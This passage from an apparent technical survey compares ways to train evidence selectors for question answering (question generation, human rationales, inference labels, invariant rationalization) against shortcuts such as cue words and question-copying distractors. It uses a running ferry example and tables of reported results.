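Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, avoid both methods by using question likelihood to choose training targets. They study questions for which several derivations, or "solutions", lead to the correct answer, though usually only one is right. In one example, a passage mentions the year 1876 twice, first as the date of the battle the question asks about and then as the date of an event during the battle. Copying either mention gives the correct answer.

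Their method starts from a list of solutions that all give the correct answer, and then repeats two steps:

1. Draw a solution according to the answering model's current probabilities, and train a question generator to reconstruct the question from it.
2. Find the solution on the list that gives the question the highest likelihood, and train the answering model to produce it.

The method has no w to set, because it uses the answer to filter candidates and question likelihood only to rank those that pass. On the ferry passage, it would list the selections from which the predictor answers yes and choose S1 and S2 over S3. Unlike the generator in the combined score, Shao and colleagues' generator also reads the passage, because a solution such as a number or an equation contains too little text to reconstruct a question from.

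Shao and colleagues tested their method on DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic with figures from a passage. The method's answer F1 was 72.9, compared with 72.4 for the best method that chose solutions by the model's confidence. The methods differed far more in how often their solutions were right. The researchers examined 50 questions that three methods had answered correctly with different solutions. Their method had the right solution for 58 per cent of them, compared with 30 and 10 per cent for the two confidence-based methods. The sample is small and includes only questions on which the solutions differed, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

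The same paper tested a comparison method that used reinforcement learning, with the question's likelihood as part of the reward. The method started from a trained DROP model, but after 1,000 steps F1 had dropped to 36.3, despite attempts to stabilise training. This is one implementation on one dataset, but it is a reason to try fixed targets or a differentiable choice before trying sampling.

The quality of the generator also matters. On a difficult subset of WikiSQL, where a solution is a database query, the answering model produced the right query for 45.6 per cent of test questions when its generator had started from a pretrained language model, and for 24.9 per cent when the generator had no pretraining. The share of correct answers was 68.4 and 67.5 per cent respectively, so a developer who compared the generators by answer accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

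### Choosing the weight

The derivation suggests a weight of 1 on the total log-likelihood of the question. The ferry question has 11 words, so this is equivalent to w = 11 on the average log-likelihood per word. S1 and S2 would then gain 13.2 from the question term, while the answer term separates them from S3 by only 0.02. At that weight the answer has almost no influence, and the selector picks text that resembles the question. A much smaller w lets both terms affect the selection.

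The right value of w also depends on the length penalty. The ferry calculation used a penalty of 0.05 per sentence. With the information-bottleneck penalty from earlier, the penalty for each extra sentence is 1.10, S3 leads by 1.12, and w has to exceed 0.93 before the extractor selects S1 and S2. A weight copied from another system may therefore have no effect on the selection. If the extractor compares only selections of equal length, w no longer depends on the penalty, but a developer rarely knows in advance how many sentences a question needs.

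If some development passages have human rationales, the developer can train with several weights, such as 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and keep the weight that gives the highest rationale F1, much as Paranjape and colleagues did for their extractor. The selector still trains without marked evidence, but the system as a whole has used some to choose the weight.

Without human rationales, answer accuracy is a partial guide to the quality of the selected sentences. Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a predictor on human rationales, and its answer score on BoolQ was 85.9, compared with 65.2 for the extractor that chose its own sentences. The scores were 76.6 and 62.1 on MultiRC, and 91.8 and 84.7 on FEVER. Better evidence should therefore raise accuracy, especially on BoolQ, although some of the BoolQ gap may come from evidence outside the part of the text the extractor received. If accuracy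 instead falls as w increases, the selector is probably choosing sentences that are on the question's topic but don't answer it. Stable accuracy is harder to interpret, as Shao and colleagues' WikiSQL results show, so someone still has to read a sample of the selections at each weight.

### When a sentence copies the question

Suppose the ferry passage has a fourth sentence, S4: "A rival company denied that ice would ever stop its winter service." It is about a different company and gives no reason to answer yes. But it contains five of the question's six content words, four of the question's words in a row ("stop its winter service"), and the word "ice". A language model would find the question easy to predict from it. Suppose the average is −1.1 per word, and the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 from S4. At w = 0.1, the scores are:

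| Selection | log p(yes) | Length penalty | Question term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | −0.105 | 0.05 | −0.280 | −0.435 |
| S1, S2 | −0.128 | 0.10 | −0.160 | −0.388 |
| S4 | −0.163 | 0.05 | −0.110 | −0.323 |

S4 scores highest, and no value of w would make the pair S1 and S2 score highest instead. S4 is already slightly ahead of the pair at w = 0, because it avoids the penalty for a second sentence, and raising w widens the gap. Of the three selections, S3 scores highest when w is below about 0.034, and S4 scores highest above that. Removing the length penalty would let the pair score highest when w is between about 0.02 and 0.07, but it would also remove the pressure to leave out irrelevant sentences.

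The question-generation term has replaced one shortcut with another. The combined objective might therefore do worse than answer-only training when tested on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, which also copy the question's wording.

Shinoda and colleagues found that question generators tend to copy words from the passage. They also tested the effect of training BERT on generated questions before training it on SQuAD. They called a SQuAD question hard if at most 30 per cent of its words occur in the passage. The table gives the percentage of hard test questions answered exactly correctly. The last row gives the result for their own method.

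| Added training questions | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 77.9 |
| HarvestingQG | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| SemanticQG | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| InfoHCVAE | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| VQAG | 71.6 | 77.3 |
| Questions with synonyms | 73.6 | 78.4 |

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that generated questions frequently harm performance on questions with low overlap, but their results are mixed. With BERT-large, all four generators lowered the score on these questions, but with BERT-base three of the four raised it. Judging from the overall averages, they make up only 6 or 7 per cent of the test set, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise. The generators were also recurrent networks from before large pretrained models became usual for this task. The evidence that generators tend to copy is stronger than the evidence that their questions make an answering model worse.

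In their own method, they replace each content word that a question shares with its passage with a random synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and keep the new question if the overlap has fallen. For example, "heresy" becomes "heterodoxy" in "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" This produced about 70,000 questions, compared with 432,000 to 1.2 million from the generators. The gain on hard questions came with a small loss on the others for BERT-large, from 79.3 to 77.9. The replacements can also be clumsy, as when "How many documents remain classified?" became "How many text file remain classified?"

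An extractor could use the same idea in two ways. The developer could train the question generator on reworded questions, so it learns to predict "stop" from "ended". Or the generator could score several paraphrases of the question, replacing "stop" with "halt" and "service" with "crossings", for example, and average the results. Paraphrasing should lower S4's score more than those of S1 and S2, since S4 depends more on exact repetition. For the extractor to select the evidence at w = 0.1, S1 and S2 would need an average at least 0.16 per word higher than S4's. A language model can now write much better paraphrases than random synonym substitution produces, but S4 would still closely match the question's topic, so this remedy may not be enough.

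A more targeted check compares the question with an altered copy. If the copy asks whether the *rival* company stopped its winter service because of ice, S4 should make the copy at least as likely as the real question. S1 and S2, which mention boats and no rival, should make the question about the ferry company more likely. Scoring log p(q | z) − log p(q′ | z), where q′ is the altered question, would cancel most of the credit for words that both versions share. Choosing the alteration is difficult. For example, changing "ice" to "strikes" would still leave S4 looking like good evidence, because S4 mentions ice.

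Real evidence often repeats the question's words, so a developer can reduce the credit for copying but cannot treat copying as proof of a bad selection. A simpler rule that banned every sentence sharing words with the question would also exclude S1, which contains "its winter service".

Newer models still have the underlying problem. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025) reports it in language models that rank passages by relevance, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that shared words can distort the similarity between large language models' internal representations of texts. Neither paper measures question likelihood, but both suggest that replacing a small generator with a large one won't automatically remove the preference for S4.

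### Finding answer sentences without answers

*AutoEQA* (Varanasi, Amin and Neumann, 2021) trained BERT to reconstruct SQuAD questions with no answer term in the loss, using the dataset's 87,594 pairs of questions and paragraphs without the answers. The encoder reads the question and the paragraph, gives each sentence a probability, and divides that probability among the names and phrases in the sentence. The decoder, which shares the encoder's weights, reads the paragraph with these phrases marked according to their probabilities and is trained to generate the question. To lower the loss, the encoder has to mark phrases that make the question more likely.

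The table shows how often each method's top sentence contained the answer.

| Method | Correct sentence, per cent |
|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, a general model of sentence similarity | 63.5 |
| Reconstructing a missing sentence instead of the question | 75.0 |
| TF-IDF word matching | 81.2 |
| AutoEQA, BERT-base | 87.6 |
| AutoEQA, BERT-large | 90.3 |
| Best supervised selector in the comparison | 92.1 |

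AutoEQA comes within two points of a supervised selector without using answer labels, which is impressive. But word matching alone finds 81.2 per cent of the sentences, because SQuAD's questions tend to repeat the wording of their paragraphs, so AutoEQA's gain of 6 to 9 points over word matching is more informative. That gain doesn't show that AutoEQA could reject a sentence like S4, since ordinary SQuAD paragraphs contain few sentences written to resemble the question.

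AutoEQA was much worse at finding the answer within the sentence. Its answer F1 was 53.4 with BERT-large, compared with 90.9 for the same model trained on answers. The candidate phrases limited F1 to 88, which explains only a small part of the difference. Reconstructing the question can show where the relevant text is without showing which phrase answers it, so a rationale extractor still needs the answer term.

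Varanasi and colleagues removed every candidate phrase that overlapped with the question, because such phrases help generate the question without being the answer. They found that this helped training avoid poor solutions, so a version of the copying problem arose even though their task had no deliberate distractors. Removing overlapping phrases is safer than removing overlapping sentences, since an answer rarely repeats the question.

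The other detail concerns the KL term. When they included it, the encoder soon stopped making informative choices, a failure known as posterior collapse. They first trained without the term, then added it at a weight of at most 0.1. Collapse was probably easier because their decoder reads the whole paragraph and can generate a plausible question without using the marks. A generator that reads only the selected sentences has no other text to use, although it can still rely on common phrasing.

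### Modelling sets of sentences

Extractors can also improve without generating the question. Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, keep the answer-only objective but change how the selector chooses. Their system, HUG, first gives a probability to each possible set of documents, then to each possible set of sentences within a document, and finally generates the answer from the chosen sentences:

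p(y | x, q) = Σ p(documents | x, q) × Πᵢ p(zᵢ | document i, q) × p(y | z, q)

The sum runs over sets of documents and sentences, and zᵢ is the set of sentences selected from document i. Training computes the sum over only the most probable sets. On HotpotQA, for example, it uses the top ten pairs of documents and the top nine sets of sentences for each pair. HUG considers at most four sentences on HotpotQA and three on the other datasets.

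HUG scores whole sets, so it can handle evidence that is useful only in combination. It can compare the pair S1 and S2 directly with S3, without first selecting S1 alone. But it still scores S3 higher, because S3 gives "yes" the higher probability.

One HotpotQA question asks which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi went to live after becoming earl of Northumbria. One article says that William the Conqueror sent Copsi to York, and another says that York lies where the Ouse meets the Foss. A version of HUG that scored documents separately chose an article about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, which shares a phrase with the question. The full version, which scores documents jointly, chose the right pair. Across all bridge questions like this one, joint scoring raised rationale F1 from 55.2 to 71.0, but answer F1 only from 71.6 to 75.7. On comparison questions, where each document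 is relevant independently, joint scoring made almost no difference to the rationales.

Zhao and colleagues mainly compare HUG with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which they adapted to score each sentence separately. They measure rationale F1 at the sentence level, and the small version of HUG has the same number of parameters as RAG.

| Dataset | Rationale F1: RAG | Rationale F1: HUG, small | Rationale F1: HUG, large | Answer F1: RAG | Answer F1: HUG, small | Answer F1: HUG, large |
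|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 67.1 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 66.8 | 73.5 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 34.2 | 44.4 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 39.1 |
| FEVER | 80.7 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| MultiRC | 44.9 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

HUG's gain over RAG is large on HotpotQA and small elsewhere. On MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset built by joining single-step questions, a supervised system reached a rationale F1 of 75.2, so modelling sets leaves most of the problem unsolved there. On FEVER, one sentence is usually enough to check a claim, so modelling sets can improve little.

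An experiment on MultiRC tests an idea close to the argument for generating the question. HUG normally generates the text of all the answer options and a verdict on each. When Zhao and colleagues replaced this generator with a classifier that only judged the options, rationale F1 fell from 48.4 to 20.0. On FEVER, where the generator produces little more than "supported" or "refuted", the two versions scored 81.5 and 82.0. Zhao and colleagues point out that common sense is often enough to answer MultiRC questions. For example, a classifier can guess without reading the passage that a judge speaking about the law called it "not vindictive". A model that has to generate every word of the options benefits more from having the right sentences.

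This suggests that a good part of HUG's success on MultiRC comes from predicting text instead of a label, which the question term also requires. But switching from a generator to a classifier also changed the language model from BART to RoBERTa, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect.

On MultiRC, HUG took 11,544 seconds to train, compared with 444 for an earlier extractor that scores single sentences or pairs, and it took ten times as long to answer. HUG has to run its answer generator for each of 80 candidate sets per training example. A question term would add another run for each set.

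### Comparing the results

The studies in this section used different measures. Sachan and colleagues counted passages containing the answer, Varanasi and colleagues counted sentences containing it, and Shao and colleagues judged equations and queries. Only QUASER and HUG have reported results for agreement with human rationales on ERASER data, and Zhao and colleagues left QUASER out of their comparison.

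Scores from different papers can mislead even on the same dataset. These are for extractors trained without human rationales:

| Extractor | Unit of F1 | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck (Paranjape and colleagues) | Tokens | 42.7 | 24.9 |
| Best pair of sentences (*Why do you think that?*) | Tokens | 77.5 | 27.7 |
| RAG by sentence (Zhao and colleagues) | Sentences | 80.7 | 44.9 |
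| HUG, small (Zhao and colleagues) | Sentences | 81.5 | 48.4 |

The second row comes from *Why do you think that?* (2020), which describes the earlier extractor in the speed comparison. That extractor scores nearly 35 points higher on FEVER than the information-bottleneck extractor, with no question generation and a model of about the same size. Much of this difference probably comes from the number of sentences selected. The information-bottleneck extractor keeps a fixed 20 per cent of each FEVER passage, but the marked evidence is often a single sentence, so the extractor loses precision even when it finds that sentence. RAG selects exactly one sentence on FEVER and scores almost as well as HUG.

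Scores on MultiRC also vary widely between runs. The extractor that selects pairs scored 27.7 with a standard deviation of 6.7, and a version that selects one sentence scored 20.9 with a standard deviation of 14.8. A gain of a few points in a single run would therefore be weak evidence that a new training term helps.

To measure what the question term contributes, a developer would need to train the same extractor with w = 0 and with a positive w, using several random seeds and keeping the number of selected sentences and the language models fixed. HUG would be a convenient starting point because the developer could add question generation without changing the selector, by multiplying each term in HUG's sum by the question's likelihood raised to a small power. The test set should include passages with a sentence like S4, since ordinary passages may reward a model for copying the question's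 words.

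## Supervising the selection with labels and other signals

Question generation needs no annotation, but it can favour a sentence like S4, which only repeats the question. Other ways to guide the selector are to have people mark the evidence, have a model predict it, or compare data from several sources during training. Each has its own drawback.

### Human rationales

A selector trained on human rationales incurs a loss of −log θ for each marked sentence and −log(1 − θ) for each unmarked one, where θ is its probability of keeping the sentence. Suppose annotators marked S1 and S2, but the selector keeps each of them with probability 0.1 and S3 with probability 0.9. The loss is then 6.91. It falls to 0.32 if the selector instead keeps S1 and S2 with probability 0.9 and S3 with probability 0.1. In the earlier calculation, the answer term and the length penalty together favoured S3 by only 0.07,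 so the label loss should outweigh the shortcut even if it is given a low weight.

FiD-Ex learns from labels of this kind. It writes its answer and then lists its evidence. Earlier models with this design wrote the evidence out word by word and could invent text to justify a wrong answer. Lakhotia and colleagues put a numbered marker before each sentence and trained FiD-Ex to write only the markers as its evidence. For the ferry question, it would learn to write "True" and then the markers for S1 and S2. The model can't change the wording of the sentences it cites, but it can still write a marker that matches no sentence.

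FiD-Ex also splits a long passage into as many as ten chunks, encodes each chunk with the question, and combines the encoded chunks when it writes the output. Lakhotia and colleagues tried training it on Natural Questions and HotpotQA before the target dataset. The table gives token F1 after each addition. They used longer inputs only for the three datasets with long documents.

| Dataset | Evidence written out | Sentence markers | Longer input | Extra training |
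|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 46.9 | 50.3 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| Movies | 30.0 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 14.8 | 29.4 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| MultiRC | 67.2 | 72.3 | – | 71.8 |
| FEVER | 71.0 | 83.3 | – | 83.8 |

Markers helped on every dataset, and the model didn't need all the labels. With 2,000 of FEVER's roughly 98,000 training examples, token F1 was still 80.0 without the extra training. With 2,000 of MultiRC's 24,000, it was 65.9.

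Lakhotia and colleagues read 50 BoolQ selections that did not exactly match the annotators'. Of these, 74 per cent were adequate evidence or included everything the annotators had marked. The BoolQ score therefore understates how often FiD-Ex finds usable evidence. But the labels don't make FiD-Ex's answer depend on that evidence, since it generates the answer first.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, trained the same BERT model with and without human rationales. They also tried three training signals that need no labels:

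- Consistency rewards the model for scoring sentences similarly after random words are masked.
- Faithfulness rewards a selection if the model's prediction stays the same with only the selected sentences and changes with only the others.
- Confidence rewards sentence scores that indicate how confident the model is in its answer.

The table gives macro-averaged F1 for the selected sentences, which is not comparable with token F1.

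| Training signal for the selection | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| No separate signal | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| Consistency | 46.9 | 38.1 | 63.8 |
| Faithfulness | 51.6 | 24.4 | 64.6 |
| Confidence | 57.5 | 25.4 | 60.0 |
| All three | 57.3 | 37.4 | 63.6 |

The three signals helped on film reviews but were a poor substitute for labels on the other two tasks. This is unsurprising, because a model could satisfy all three signals by always selecting S3 and answering from the word "officially".

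The 38-point gap on FEVER probably overstates how much labels help in general. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that their model does badly without labels because it encodes all the sentences together, which spreads information between them and makes them all seem about equally important. HUG, which models sets of sentences, reached a sentence F1 of 81.5 on FEVER without labels.

High agreement with annotators is also weak evidence of how the model reaches its answer. The FEVER model trained on human rationales kept its original verdict in 85.1 per cent of cases when it received only the sentences it had selected, and in the same share of cases when it received only those it had rejected. FEVER passages often contain more than one good piece of evidence, which explains part of this result. But the model also classified 75.7 per cent of claims correctly without the passage, compared with 89.4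 per cent with it.

Atanasova and colleagues report that their extra signals reduced this reliance on the claim, but the evidence on FEVER is weak. Adding the consistency signal to supervision with human rationales lowered the claim-only F1 from 75.6 to 68.2 but left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Labels from an inference model

Yeo and colleagues stretch a small number of human rationales further with a natural language inference model. Their method has three steps:

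1. Turn 10 per cent of the human rationales into inference examples. A marked sentence entails a true claim and contradicts a false one, and every unmarked sentence is neutral. Fine-tune the inference model on these examples.
2. Run this model on every sentence in the training set. Label a sentence as evidence if it entails a claim known to be true or contradicts one known to be false.
3. Train the selector on these labels.

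For a yes/no question, the question takes the place of the claim. The table compares sentence F1 with their reruns of the information-bottleneck extractor.

| Selector | Human rationales used | FEVER | MultiRC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | None | 38.9 | 23.1 | 10.3 |
| Information bottleneck | 25% | 38.4 | 52.7 | 11.4 |
| Inference labels | 10% | 80.1 | 56.4 | 29.6 |
| Direct supervision | 100% | 83.4 | 64.1 | 76.0 |

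Inference labels more than double the score of the unsupervised extractor, but that extractor uses no human rationales. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the lead over it is 42 points on FEVER and about 4 on MultiRC. The FEVER lead may be inflated, since the extractor scored much higher on FEVER in its original paper.

Training directly on a few labels may work just as well. FiD-Ex reached a sentence F1 of 80.1 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC with 2,000 training examples for each, fewer than the 9,800 or so and 2,400 or so that make up 10 per cent of those training sets. The comparison is rough because FiD-Ex is a larger model and its answer doesn't depend on the selection. Still, a developer should try direct supervision before adding an inference model.

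The method depends on the human rationales. Without step 1, agreement with annotators fell by 59 per cent on MultiRC and 61 per cent on BoolQ. However, raising the share of labels from 10 to 50 per cent only improved F1 on MultiRC from 56.4 to 58.0.

The main weakness appears on BoolQ, where the marked evidence can run to six sentences in a row but the inference model judges one sentence at a time. The selector chose only a fifth as many sentences as the annotators had. The ferry passage could cause the same problem if the inference model judged S1 and S2 separately and labeled both neutral, because the selector would then have no evidence to learn from.

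This signal should, however, handle S4 better than question likelihood does. S4 repeats much of the question, but a rival's denial doesn't entail that the ferry company stopped its service. In tests with distractor sentences on FEVER, the selector trained on inference labels chose 32 per cent of the distractors, compared with 55 per cent for direct supervision and 100 per cent for the information bottleneck with a quarter of the labels. On MultiRC, the figures were 67, 68 and 93 per cent, so the selector had almost no advantage over direct supervision.

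### Labels from deleting and inserting sentences

The answering model can also produce evidence labels itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, do this for HotpotQA. They start with the sentence containing the answer and repeatedly add the sentence s with the highest value of:

p(y | q, E ∪ {s}) − p(y | q, D \ (E ∪ {s}))

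E is the set of sentences chosen so far, and D is the text of the two relevant paragraphs. The first term is high if the chosen sentences are enough to get the correct answer y. The second is low if the model can't find the answer in the rest of D. The search stops when the best score is negative or after five rounds.

On the training data, these labels had 87 per cent recall and 61 per cent precision against the sentences that annotators had marked. Testing both insertion and deletion gave an F1 of 69.4, while a method that only inserted sentences scored 54.1. A much simpler retrieval method that aligns words scored 66.2, so the improvement over it is small.

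Lee and colleagues also build passages that contain the answer but not all the evidence for it, for example by pairing a relevant paragraph with an irrelevant one. They train a second predictor to answer from these passages, and train the main predictor to move its probabilities away from the second's. This worked better than penalising confident answers, which can also lower the model's confidence when the evidence is complete.

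They tested the model on all the development questions and on 1,653 harder ones that a single-paragraph model got completely wrong. The full system had an answer F1 of 70.2 on all questions and 44.6 on the harder ones, compared with 66.4 and 40.8 without the evidence labels and the incomplete passages. This 3.8-point gain on each set is a better estimate of the method's value than the comparison with the single-paragraph model, which scored zero on the harder set by design.

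The method still needs some labels, because it uses HotpotQA's record of which two paragraphs are relevant. A larger problem is that it can copy the answering model's shortcut into the labels it produces. The ferry model from the deletion test gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 with "officially" and 0.62 without it. A yes/no question has no answer sentence, so the search starts with no sentences selected. S3 scores 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28, while S1 and S2 each score −0.28, so the method labels S3 as evidence. Lee and colleagues' results also depended on the model, with an F1 of 56.8 instead of 69.4 when they derived the labels from the single-paragraph model.

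### Keeping text whose link to the answer is stable

Invariant rationalization, the method that Chang and colleagues tested with added punctuation, replaces evidence labels with information about where each example came from. It divides the training data into groups, called environments, and looks for text that predicts the answer equally well in all of them. The objective is:

maximise I(y; z) subject to y ⟂ e | z

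The constraint means that once the selected text z is known, knowing the environment e adds no information about the answer y. In question answering, both parts would also condition on the question.

Chang and colleagues use their beer example to show how little the environments need to differ. The first environment has the probabilities given earlier, with all three parts of the review right 90 per cent of the time. In the second, favourable comments on smell appear in 60 per cent of reviews instead of 50. The comments on smell are still right 90 per cent of the time, but a favourable overall verdict is now right 92.6 per cent of the time and an unfavourable one 86.7 per cent. The figures for palate are 91.2 and 88.3 per cent. Only the comments on smell therefore satisfy the constraint.

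Training uses a selector and two predictors. Both predictors read the selected text, but only one also receives the environment. If their losses are Lᵢ without the environment and Lₑ with it, the selector minimises:

Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

The function h can be max(0, t), which penalizes the selector whenever access to the environment lowers the predictor's loss. Suppose the ferry passages come equally from two newspapers, and the answer is yes for 95 per cent of passages containing "officially" in one and 65 per cent in the other. If the selector keeps only that word, the best predictor without access to the environment assigns yes a probability of 0.80 and has a loss of 0.50. The best predictor that also receives the newspaper as input has a loss of 0.42. If λ were large, the penalty for this gap of 0.08 would outweigh S3's small lead.

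If the figure were 80 per cent in both newspapers, the gap would be zero and the method would not penalize selecting "officially". The environments therefore have to differ in how well the cue predicts the answer. Putting all the passages with "officially" in one group and the rest in another would not help, because the selected word would already reveal the group.

For beer reviews, Chang and colleagues suggest using the brand as the environment. A question-answering developer might use the publication, the topic or the team of annotators. Real evidence must also relate to the answer in the same way in every environment. If one team accepts S1 and S2 as showing that ice ended the service and another requires an explicit statement, the constraint would penalize selecting S1 and S2, even though they are real evidence.

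Sometimes the data has no useful groups. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) proposes corrupting the text so that only spurious cues remain, training a predictor on it, and grouping examples with similar predictions. It also warns that groups can be too small to show which links are stable. Another method, EIIL, uses a trained model to find the split that most violates invariance. In most cases reported in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), the resulting groups differed substantially in their share of minority examples. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) avoids groups by using altered rationales to estimate whether the selected text is necessary and sufficient for the answer.

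### When human rationales leave the shortcut in place

Human rationales are the most direct signal, but they don't reliably stop a selector from choosing misleading text. The distractor tests described earlier showed this for the information-bottleneck extractor. *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found the same with Lei and colleagues' design, and also compared human rationales with labels for the distractors.

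One experiment compared three extractors, using automatically generated distractors in the style of Jia and Liang inserted at random places in MultiRC and FEVER passages. The first extractor was trained on ordinary passages to select human rationales. The second was trained on passages with distractors to keep everything except the inserted words. The third was trained on the same altered passages to select only the human rationale. The table shows how much of the inserted text each extractor selected.

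| Model and dataset | Human rationales | Distractor labels | Human rationales on altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 87.5% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| BERT, FEVER | 66.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 92.4% | 6.0% | 32.1% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 60.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The extractors trained on human rationales alone kept only 8 to 18 per cent of the other words, so they were selecting the distractors specifically. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the distractors' close resemblance to the question. MultiRC makes the problem worse because its annotators marked the same sentences for every answer option. A selector can learn those labels without learning which option the sentences support.

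Accuracy on passages with distractors followed a similar pattern. On FEVER, an ordinary BERT model scored 78.9 per cent, the extractor trained on human rationales 76.7, and the one trained on distractor labels 87.7. The extractor trained on distractor labels kept over 95 per cent of the original text, so it filtered out distractors well but explained predictions poorly. An extractor trained on human rationales with altered passages scored 87.5 per cent while keeping about a quarter of the text. On MultiRC, this combination gave higher accuracy than distractor labels with BERT, but lower accuracy with RoBERTa.

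Distractor labels take almost no effort to produce, because the developer knows where the inserted text is. But they don't help with a misleading sentence like S3 that is already in the passage.

Ross et al. studied free-text explanations that the model writes after its answer. They compared six models of 140 to 774 million parameters, trained with and without human explanations, on natural language inference and commonsense questions. To test for shortcuts, they selected questions where words that usually accompany the right answer pointed to a wrong one. Explanations helped some models when training data was scarce, but with more data they often reduced robustness. Within each model family, the larger model usually benefited more.

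The content of the explanations also mattered. With 1,000 inference examples, explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard cases by 2.0 points from 73.8, while explanations shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.5. On the hard commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and explaining why the others were wrong lowered it by 3.7. These differences are at most about two standard errors. The experiment is also an imperfect guide to extractors, because a model that writes its explanation after answering does not have to use the explanation to answer.

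In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a control that earlier work had lacked. They trained some classifiers to direct their attention to human rationales and others to direct it to the same number of randomly chosen words, usually outside the rationale. On ordinary sentiment, hate-speech and stance data, training with random words often improved accuracy about as much as training with rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that both add noise, which prevents overfitting. When they shuffled the training labels, only the models without attention training began to overfit.

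A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use the marked text. The human rationales did better when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a cue in 500 film reviews. In some of the training reviews, they ended sentences with exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. The table shows classification F1 for BERT with a squared-error penalty on attention.

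| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No attention training | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cue absent | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | Cue reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 75% | Cue absent | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

When 75 per cent of training reviews contained the cue, human rationales greatly improved the results on reviews without it, but the model still followed the cue almost every time when it was reversed. DeBERTa, a stronger model, relied on the cue less. With an absolute-error penalty, human rationales raised its score on reversed cues from 0.05 to 0.37, while random words raised it to 0.20.

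Attention is an indirect way to control what a model uses. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), training attention on human rationales for film-review snippets raised the agreement between the two from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement between the rationales and a gradient-based measure of word importance barely changed, from 50.7 to 50.6. Supervising a selector should have a stronger effect, because the predictor never receives the sentences that the selector rejects.

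### Conditions for success

How well human rationales work depends partly on whether the cue is in the marked text. "Officially" is in an unmarked sentence, so a selector that learns to choose S1 and S2 removes the cue. If the word were in S1, the selector would be trained to keep it, and the predictor could still answer from that word even when the selection had a perfect F1. Fixing that would require changing the predictor or its training data.

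Word matching is harder to remove, and training on more passages of the same kind would probably reinforce it. The selector needs examples where the sentence that shares the most words with the question is wrong, and ordinary datasets contain few of them.

None of these signals can have much effect on the answer if the predictor can already get it from the question alone. The developer then needs pairs of examples with the same question but different passages and answers, so that the predictor has to use the passage to answer correctly.

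### Choosing a signal

The labels and other information available narrow the choice:

| Available information | Signal to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationales for about 2,000 examples or more | Direct supervision of the selector | Sentences that resemble the question |
| Fewer human rationales, and evidence that usually fits in one sentence | Inference labels | Evidence spread over several sentences |
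| Relevant paragraphs, but no marked sentences | Labels from deletion and insertion | Cues the answering model already uses |
| Groups in which the cue predicts the answer differently | Invariant rationalization | Cues that are equally strong in every group |
| Questions and answers only | Question generation, as in QUASER | Sentences that repeat the question |

The 2,000 in the first row comes from FiD-Ex's results on FEVER and MultiRC, and other tasks may need more. Marking 2,000 passages at three minutes each would take 100 hours. A developer with a smaller budget could start with a selector trained on HotpotQA's marked sentences, since similar extra training helped FiD-Ex most when labels were scarce.

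The choice of signal depends as much on the shortcut as on the budget. For a cue unrelated to the question, such as "officially", question generation is a reasonable first choice because it needs no annotation. Invariant rationalization is worth trying if the word's link to "yes" varies between sources. If the selector is matching words, as with S4, question generation could make things worse. Distractor labels take little enough effort to try first in that case, combined with human rationales if the selection has to stay short.

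If the selector and predictor created the link during training, the attack and complement control described earlier address the cause more directly. Human rationales can also help, because training on them penalises the selector for choosing a full stop, regardless of how the predictor has learned to use it.

Whichever signal the developer uses, they should hold a few hundred human rationales out of training to measure rationale F1. Some of the held-out passages should contain a type of distractor that is absent from the selector's training data.

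## Evidence selection in large language models

Most of the extractors described so far are small networks that choose sentences from one passage. Large language models now do a similar job with search results. A retriever fetches passages from a large collection, and the model selects which to use before it answers.

Developers often train this choice with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward R, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the work below, compares responses to the same question:

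advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Rewarding only the final answer is the answer-only objective again, because text that leads to the right answer is rewarded even if it doesn't support that answer. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 change this reward in different ways.

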